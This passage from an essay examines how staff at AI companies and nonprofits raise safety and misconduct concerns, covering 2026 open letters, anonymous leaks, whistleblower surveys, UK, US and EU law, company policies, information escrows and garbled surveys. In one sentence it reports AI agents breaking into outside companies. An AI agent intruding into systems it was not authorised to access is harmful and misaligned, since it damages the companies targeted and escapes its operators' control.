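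Two Anthropic employees who lead safety teams publicly supported Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior people were the most worried. They probably would not have done this if they had expected the company to punish them. However, Anthropic's leaders have given similar warnings, so agreeing with Coxon about the danger was less risky than criticizing a particular launch would have been.

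Congress reacted quickly. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg described the response as broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. One senior Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Senator John Thune, the majority leader, had been working on an AI bill since before the resignation. Lawmakers also already had a reason to worry, because AI agents had broken into outside companies that summer. Coxon's letter drew their attention, but it is unclear how much it affected legislation.

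The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had far more signatories, with 1,134 at its launch on July 28 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also issued a statement in support, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Not every signatory was therefore a dissenter. An Anthropic engineer who signed, for example, was agreeing with the company's chief executive. A letter on military AI from earlier in 2026 is a better example of dissent. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged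 their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with it, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

### Public dissent and private silence

None of this rules out silence among AI company staff, because public warnings can become more common while warnings to managers become rarer. Suppose 40 researchers at a company have a safety concern each year. At first, 36 tell a manager, three keep quiet and one goes to the press. A few years later, 20 tell a manager, 16 keep quiet and four go to the press. Public warnings have quadrupled, but managers hear of little more than half as many concerns as before.

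The known cases fit the idea that people go public after failing to be heard inside their company. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, including Poulson, Gebru and Kokotajlo, and found that all six had tried internal channels first. A journalist writing in Transformer says the same of almost every source he has worked with. But neither group would include employees who gave up after a manager ignored them.

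Public letters also tend to make general claims that thousands of people can sign, such as that AI development is too fast. The warnings a company most needs to hear are more specific, such as that a particular test was inadequate, and they have to come from someone close to the work. Since 2025 such details have mostly come from anonymous sources. AIWI lists 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists, including six at OpenAI and five at xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI relied on published reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

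People sign their names to general warnings but give specific ones anonymously, which suggests that they see specific warnings as riskier for themselves, and they may be right. In another of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to compare leaked articles with internal messages and work out which employees had had access to the information. Such a tool could protect trade secrets, but a worker with a safety concern couldn't know that the company would use it only for that.

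### Surveys of AI company staff

The best way to learn about people who keep quiet is to ask them, and AIWI has tried to do so. Koch described the early results soon after AIWI began its campaign for published policies in July 2025.

- 55 percent of respondents worked at companies that said they had a whistleblowing policy, but did not know it existed or where to find it.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
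- More than 90 percent could not name any organization that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

AIWI sent separate links for each company through its own network and invited responses publicly. The survey collected no names. Koch gave percentages but no number of respondents, which makes the unanimous answer about government especially hard to interpret. If 90 percent of all AI company staff lacked confidence in the government, a random sample of 10 would be unanimous about 35 percent of the time, and a random sample of 50 only about once in 200 tries. The result could come from a very small survey, a belief that nearly everyone shares, or a network of like-minded people.

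People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey probably distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. But they are also likely to know more about whistleblowing, so the true share of staff who can't find their company's policy could be higher than 55 percent. Since the survey, OpenAI has rewritten its policy and Anthropic has published one on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the figures may be out of date for those companies.

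The written answers in AIWI's *AI Companies* help explain the distrust. One respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who took training on internal whistleblowing. If so, some people there would avoid the training for the same reason they would avoid the hotline.

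Colleagues can add to the pressure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves when everyone gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value. A researcher whose warning delays a launch could cost the whole team money. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a proposal for outside reviews, not a study of AI company staff.

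AIWI and Coventry University have since opened a more careful survey to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns and which channels they would use. The survey also includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents need not name their employer, which should make them more candid but will make it harder to link their answers to events at any one company.

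### The obstacles, ranked by evidence

The table ranks the obstacles by how well the evidence supports each one, from strongest to weakest.

| Obstacle | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that threaten money or forbid criticism | OpenAI admitted that its exit terms existed and removed them, and an arbitrator enforced Meta's agreement with Wynn-Williams | They mainly restrict people who have left |
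| Discipline for sharing information | Google and OpenAI dismissed critics and cited their information rules | The companies deny retaliating, and nobody has measured the effect on colleagues |
| Not knowing or trusting the official channels | Survey answers collected by AIWI | Respondents chose to take part, and their number is unknown |
| Doubt about whether a concern is serious | About half of the respondents to the same survey | The same problems, and the doubt may sometimes be justified |
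| A belief that nobody will act | Gebru's email and Wynn-Williams's account of her warnings | Both women went on warning people |
| Mishandled misconduct complaints | Whittaker's account of what followed the Google walkout | She described retaliation for protesting, and no known employee has said that a mishandled complaint made them withhold a safety warning |

The order reflects how easy each obstacle is to prove as well as how much it matters. A journalist can publish a contract, but an employee who hears how a harassment complaint ended and decides not to mention a failed test leaves no document. The employee may not even be aware that the complaint influenced the decision. Misconduct handling could therefore matter more than its place in the order suggests.

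But, as the separate-problems view holds, the higher obstacles would exist even at a company that handled every harassment complaint perfectly. To find out whether misconduct handling adds another obstacle, a survey would have to ask people with similar safety concerns what they knew about earlier complaints, then compare the answers of those who raised their concerns with the answers of those who didn't.

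## Whether misconduct and safety reports should share a channel

Organizations have to set up reporting channels even though nobody has measured how much the handling of misconduct complaints affects safety concerns. The four views recommend different measures: one trusted system for every report, separate systems, a stronger board, or protection for people accused of misconduct after they dissent.

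### One system or two

If staff generalize from one kind of case to another, handling a harassment complaint well in a shared channel builds trust in safety reporting too. Workers also don't have to decide whether a concern is about misconduct or safety. With separate channels, a researcher whose manager bullied her into dropping a bad test result would have to report the incident twice or leave out half of it.

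In the earlier worked example, a worker speaks up only if the chance of fair treatment seems higher than 75 percent. Suppose staff know of two past safety concerns, one of which the organization treated fairly, and ten misconduct complaints, nine of which it treated fairly. A worker who counts only the safety concerns puts the chance at 50 percent and stays silent. If sharing a channel leads the worker to give each misconduct complaint half the weight of a safety concern, the estimate becomes

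(1 + 0.5 × 9) / (2 + 0.5 × 10) = 0.79,

and the worker speaks up.

A shared channel does harm in an organization that handles misconduct badly. If the organization treated both safety concerns fairly but only three of the ten misconduct complaints, the same calculation lowers the worker's estimate from 100 percent to 50.

Separate systems for misconduct and safety reports keep a failure in one from spreading to the other. They also let specialists handle each kind of report, and let an organization restrict harassment complaints to a few people when a safety concern may need to reach more. But a worker can pick the wrong system and give up after being sent elsewhere, and in a nonprofit of ten people, reports from both systems may go to the same director.

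A shared intake with separate investigators would keep most of the advantages of both shared and separate channels. One person would receive every report, split those that raise both misconduct and safety concerns if the reporter agrees, and remain responsible for getting the reporter an answer on both parts. OpenAI's Compliance team already works somewhat like this. Because the arrangement relies so heavily on the person running the intake, staff also need a way to report without going through that person.

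### Stronger boards and protection for accused dissenters

If unaccountable leaders cause both problems, the remedy is a board that can overrule them. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that legal power is not enough. A board also needs information that has not passed through the chief executive. It could require the intake officer to send directors every report about a senior executive when management receives it. After a contested dismissal, it could ask the remaining staff what they concluded from it, much as the US nuclear regulator asks operators in its chilling effect letters.

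Many boards would struggle to do this. Part-time directors can rarely judge a dangerous-capability test, and in a small field they may be friends of the person accused. A stronger board can also misuse its power, for example to protect the organization's reputation.

People who fear that managers use misconduct procedures against critics want to make it harder to use misconduct as a pretext. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, which the company says had nothing to do with her concerns. They argue that almost no one could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose shifting the burden of proof. If an employer punishes someone within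 90 days of a protected report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

Such a rule would help a critic who faces a false accusation, but someone who objected to something every three months would always be within the 90-day window. Someone who expected a harassment complaint could raise an objection first to gain protection. An employer with good records could still rebut the presumption, but a nervous one might leave a harasser in place, which would harm the complainant. It seems safer to investigate critics like anyone else and have someone independent decide the punishment.

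### What the law covers

Whether a worker reports harassment, warns that a legal release is dangerous, or does both, their protection depends mostly on where they work.

Britain comes closest to protecting all three under one law. Its whistleblowing rules cover subjects including criminal offences, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice and danger to anyone's health and safety, according to the employment advice firm Peninsula. The danger need not be illegal, so a researcher who reasonably believes that a release will probably endanger people has a good case for protection.

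Since April 6, 2026, the British whistleblowing rules have also listed sexual harassment as its own category. Before that, a worker had to argue that harassment fitted one of the existing categories, according to the government's *Your Whistleblowing Protections*. Penningtons' *Harassment and the Employment Rights Act 2025* notes that the change covers harassment of other people as well as of the person reporting it.

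British employers have also had a duty since October 2024 to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 raises this to "all reasonable steps", a change the government scheduled for October 2026. The Act also extends the time limit for employment tribunal claims from three months to six, according to Slaughter and May's *Employment Rights Act 2025 Implementation Roadmap*. A longer limit would make it harder for an employer to prolong an investigation until the employee can no longer bring a claim. Critics suggested DeepMind might do this, which DeepMind denied.

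American workers have to rely on several laws. Federal discrimination law forbids retaliation against people who report harassment, but it covers only employers with at least 15 staff, which leaves out many AI safety nonprofits. California's law covers smaller employers.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some Californian workers who warn of a lawful but dangerous release. The worker must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer or contractor who noticed the same danger would not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion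 of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, proposed in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. Meanwhile, New York's attorney general asked AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The request does not itself protect workers from being fired for reporting a danger that is legal.

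The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October 2026. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

According to Gitau and colleagues, the bill would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would have to show only that the report contributed to their punishment. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but see two serious weaknesses in it.

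- The bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. A company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker has no protection.
- It leaves out people who work for outside evaluators. A researcher who tests a company's model on behalf of another organization might see the company misreport the results, but has no employment or contract with that company.

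The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. A release that complies with every rule would normally fall outside the directive, but the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so a worker who reported the release could argue that it did so. Separate equality laws usually cover harassment.

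| Law | Reports harassment | Warns of a lawful but dangerous release | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK whistleblowing law | Protected if sexual | Protected if the worker reasonably believes it endangers health or safety | Protected for each report |
| US federal discrimination law | Protected at employers with 15 or more staff | Not protected | Protected for the harassment report |
| California's SB 53 | Not protected, but other state law applies | Protected for some safety staff, if the risk is catastrophic | Protected for the warning, with the same limits |
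| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Probably not protected | Would be protected, unless the company responded "appropriately" | Would be protected for the warning |
| EU whistleblower directive | Usually not protected, but equality law applies | Protected only if the release defeats the purpose of EU rules | Protected for the warning, with the same limit |

In the United States, a worker who reports both misconduct and a safety concern can be surprisingly vulnerable to dismissal. Suppose a Californian product engineer reports harassment, objects to a launch and then loses her job. The law protects her harassment report but not her objection. The company could argue that it fired her for objecting to the launch, which is generally lawful because American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Few companies would want to say this publicly, but a worker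 who knows the law might keep her two reports separate, or make only one.

Limits on secrecy agreements are similarly uneven. A 2022 federal law stops employers from enforcing secrecy clauses about sexual harassment if the worker signed before the dispute arose. California goes further by barring settlements from hiding the facts of a harassment or discrimination claim once the worker has filed it with a court or agency, and by barring exit agreements from stopping people from discussing unlawful acts at work. Neither law would free someone to discuss a dangerous release that broke no rule, as many of OpenAI's former employees might have wanted to do in 2024. Hoffman and Lampmann, who consider such state laws often incomplete, argue that courts should generally refuse to enforce agreements that conceal wrongdoing.

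In Britain, a worker's report of sexual harassment now overrides any confidentiality clause, according to Ashurst's *The Employment Rights Act*. The government has also consulted on a wider ban on secrecy agreements in harassment and discrimination cases, expected in 2027, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*.

### What organizations have published

Few AI companies had published a full reporting policy by 2025, so the table compares only OpenAI, Anthropic and PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

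| | OpenAI | Anthropic | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Managers, human resources, legal, Compliance or an anonymous hotline | An anonymous channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with separate policies for other misconduct | One safeguarding contact or a deputy |
| Reports about leaders | Serious reports may go to the board's Audit Committee | Under the 2025 scaling policy, reports about the officer who administers it can go to board members | An outside adviser or board contact, "to be confirmed" |
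| What is public | The policy, but very little about cases | The policy on scaling breaches | The harassment policy, with no provision for publishing outcomes |

PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* is in some respects better than the policies of many larger organizations. It promises an acknowledgment within three working days, gives the accused a chance to respond, and explains that confidentiality doesn't guarantee anonymity. It also states that a complaint made in good faith is not false merely because nobody could substantiate it.

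But the same safeguarding contact receives the complaint, investigates it and decides the outcome, consulting senior leaders where appropriate. Anyone who wants to complain about that contact or a senior leader, or to challenge an outcome, has to go to the outside adviser, whom the policy does not name. A small organization could fix this with few resources by finding one trusted outsider. The Centre for Effective Altruism introduced its new policies only after a case had gone badly wrong.

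OpenAI has more people to investigate a complaint, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the board whose committee may receive the most serious complaints. A policy should name who investigates the chief executive and bar that investigator from sharing the file with the chief executive.

Contractors and outside testers, such as Nathan Labenz at OpenAI, also need to know which channel to use. An organization could name the channel in its testing agreement and promise not to end their access for using it.

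### Escrows

An *information escrow* keeps submitted reports sealed. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed it in *Information Escrows*, mainly for sexual harassment, where the first person to complain takes the greatest risk.

1. A worker writes down what happened, names the person responsible and gives the report to an independent agent.
2. The agent tells nobody, including the employer.
3. Another worker files a report about the same person, without knowing whether anyone else has.
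4. The agent checks that the reports match, then sends them to the authorities together.

Since neither worker knew about the other's report, similar details in both make each more believable. The secrecy also reduces the risk of copycat accusations, unless the workers have colluded.

Callisto, an American nonprofit, built an encrypted reporting system. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a system in which only an independent lawyer can decrypt a report, and only after another user names the same person. The nonprofit says the lawyer then contacts each user separately.

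*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) goes further by proposing a system that lets each person choose how many matching reports must be released with theirs. Suppose Ana wants at least one other and Ben wants at least two. After both have filed, the system releases nothing, because Ben needs another report and Ana's can't be released alone. If Cara then files and asks for one other, the system can release all three.

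The main danger is that someone who would have complained openly uses the escrow instead, no matching report arrives, and the employer hears nothing. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want users to keep the right to complain directly at any time.

It is uncertain how often reports in an escrow would match. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers in Bangladeshi garment factories and estimated that when one worker on a team reported sexual harassment, there was an 8 percent chance that another did. They conclude that rules requiring several victims would miss most cases. But they surveyed only about seven workers per team, and teams averaged about 53 people. A full team would include about four victims at their estimated overall rate of 7.7 percent, though not necessarily of the same supervisor. An escrow might therefore work better in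 those factories than the 8 percent suggests, but in a nonprofit of ten people, a victim could easily be the only one.

Safety concerns suit an escrow in one respect, because several people on a project may notice the same flaw. But a warning about a launch may be worthless the day after the launch, whereas a harassment report can still be useful a year later. A safety escrow would therefore need a deadline, perhaps a week before the launch, when the agent asks anyone whose warning is still unmatched whether to send it anyway.

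Matching is also harder for safety concerns. One researcher might report a skipped test and another a misleading summary of its results, without either realizing that both reports concern the same problem. If one escrow took both misconduct and safety reports, it should not match them on the executive's name alone. A harassment complaint and a warning about a model do not corroborate each other, and releasing both would expose two people who had each asked not to be the only one reporting a problem.

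### Garbled surveys

A *garbled survey* measures how common a problem is without revealing who reported it. Boudreau and colleagues tested one such design.

1. It asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a supervisor has sexually harassed the worker in the past year.
2. It records every "yes" as a "yes".
3. It changes one in five "no" answers, at random, into "yes".
4. It corrects the total for the artificial answers.

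Suppose 10 of 100 employees answer "yes" and 90 answer "no". The system changes about 18 of the "no" answers, so the file contains 28 recorded yeses. Since the analysts know the rate of change, they can estimate the true share:

(0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10, or 10 percent.

If the file leaks, a manager who finds a "yes" recorded for an employee can't tell whether the employee gave that answer. In this example, the chance that they did is 10 in 28, or about 36 percent.

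Older methods require respondents to randomize their own answers, for example by rolling a die and answering "yes" on certain numbers. Many people give the safe answer regardless, which makes every remaining "yes" more incriminating. The newer method removes that choice, but workers have to trust whoever runs the system.

Boudreau and colleagues tried garbling by telephone with 2,245 workers at two factories, randomly assigning them direct or garbled questions. Nearly all the workers they failed to survey could not be reached by phone.

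| What the supervisor did | Reported in the control group, asked directly | Increase from garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened the worker | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Harassed the worker physically | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Harassed the worker sexually | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The largest percentages are high partly because hardly anyone reported these things when asked directly. Still, an increase of more than four percentage points means that most of the workers willing to report physical or sexual harassment under garbling would have denied it in an ordinary survey. Chatting with workers first to build trust, or not asking which team they were on, had no clear effect overall.

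Confusion about the garbled questions probably doesn't explain the increases. About 9 percent of the workers given those questions got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but the increases were still 3.6 to 3.8 points when the researchers counted all of them as answering "no". The researchers also asked everyone one sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had just answered garbled questions were no more likely than the others to say "yes", which suggests that they were responding to the protection and not to a generally reassuring interviewer.

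The researchers could not check whether the extra reports were true, and the study covered only one company in one country. Boudreau (2026) registered a larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, with a target of 5,377 workers, to compare rates of garbling, but has not posted results.

The method is less useful for small teams. The Bangladeshi survey fixed in advance which two of every ten answers would become "yes". In a nonprofit of ten people, three recorded yeses would show that at least one person really had complained, and the director might guess who. Choosing the answers independently at random hides real complaints better but makes the estimate for ten people nearly useless. For a company of 500 where 5 percent have a complaint, the independent method has a typical error of about 2 percentage points, compared with half a point if the system fixes the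 number of changed answers.

An organization also can't open a case against anyone based on a garbled answer, because the respondent may not have given that answer. It can learn from garbled answers that people are keeping quiet, but it still needs someone to make a report.

### Measuring whether trust moves together

An organization could start by tracking the share of harassment incidents that people report. In the Bangladeshi factories, survey answers implied that about 1.9 percent of workers had reported sexual harassment by a supervisor through an internal channel, while the garbled survey put the rate of such harassment at 7.7 percent or more. So the company heard from at most about a quarter of victims. Repeating this comparison every year could show whether a rise in complaints meant more harassment or more trust.

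For safety, it could ask staff in the same survey whether they had a serious concern and whether they raised it.

To compare trust in the two kinds of reporting, an organization could ask all its staff whether they would advise a colleague against reporting misconduct there, and whether they would advise a colleague against raising a safety concern. The system would randomly change some answers before recording them, independently for each question. Suppose 1,000 people answer, and the file shows 560 noes on misconduct, 600 noes on safety, and 384 people with a "no" to both. If a real "yes" is never changed and a real "no" is kept with a probability of 0.8, two real noes from the same person are both kept with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dividing the recorded counts by these probabilities gives estimates of 700 real noes on misconduct, 750 on safety, and 600 people with a real "no"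 to both.

- 560 / 0.8 = 700 people trust the misconduct channel, so 300 don't.
- 600 / 0.8 = 750 people trust the safety channel, so 250 don't.
- 384 / 0.64 = 600 people trust both.
- 1,000 − 700 − 750 + 600 = 150 people trust neither.

If distrust of one channel were unrelated to distrust of the other, only about 75 people (30 percent of 250) would trust neither. A count of about 150 would mean that people who distrust one channel tend to distrust the other, though bad leadership could explain this as well as spillover between the channels could.

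Repeating the survey would help distinguish the two, since spillover should lower trust in the safety channel most among people who have heard about a mishandled complaint. The survey should also include a question on something unrelated, such as whether the IT department fixes problems promptly. If trust in the IT department falls just as much, staff are probably unhappy with the organization in general. Recording how long each kind of report takes to get an answer and how many reporters learn the outcome would also help, because worse handling of safety concerns might itself lower trust.

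Small nonprofits could not do this alone, but a funder could hire an independent researcher to survey 30 of them together and publish only the combined results. With about 300 respondents, the survey could show whether the two kinds of trust are correlated across the group, without showing any director the answers of ten identifiable people.
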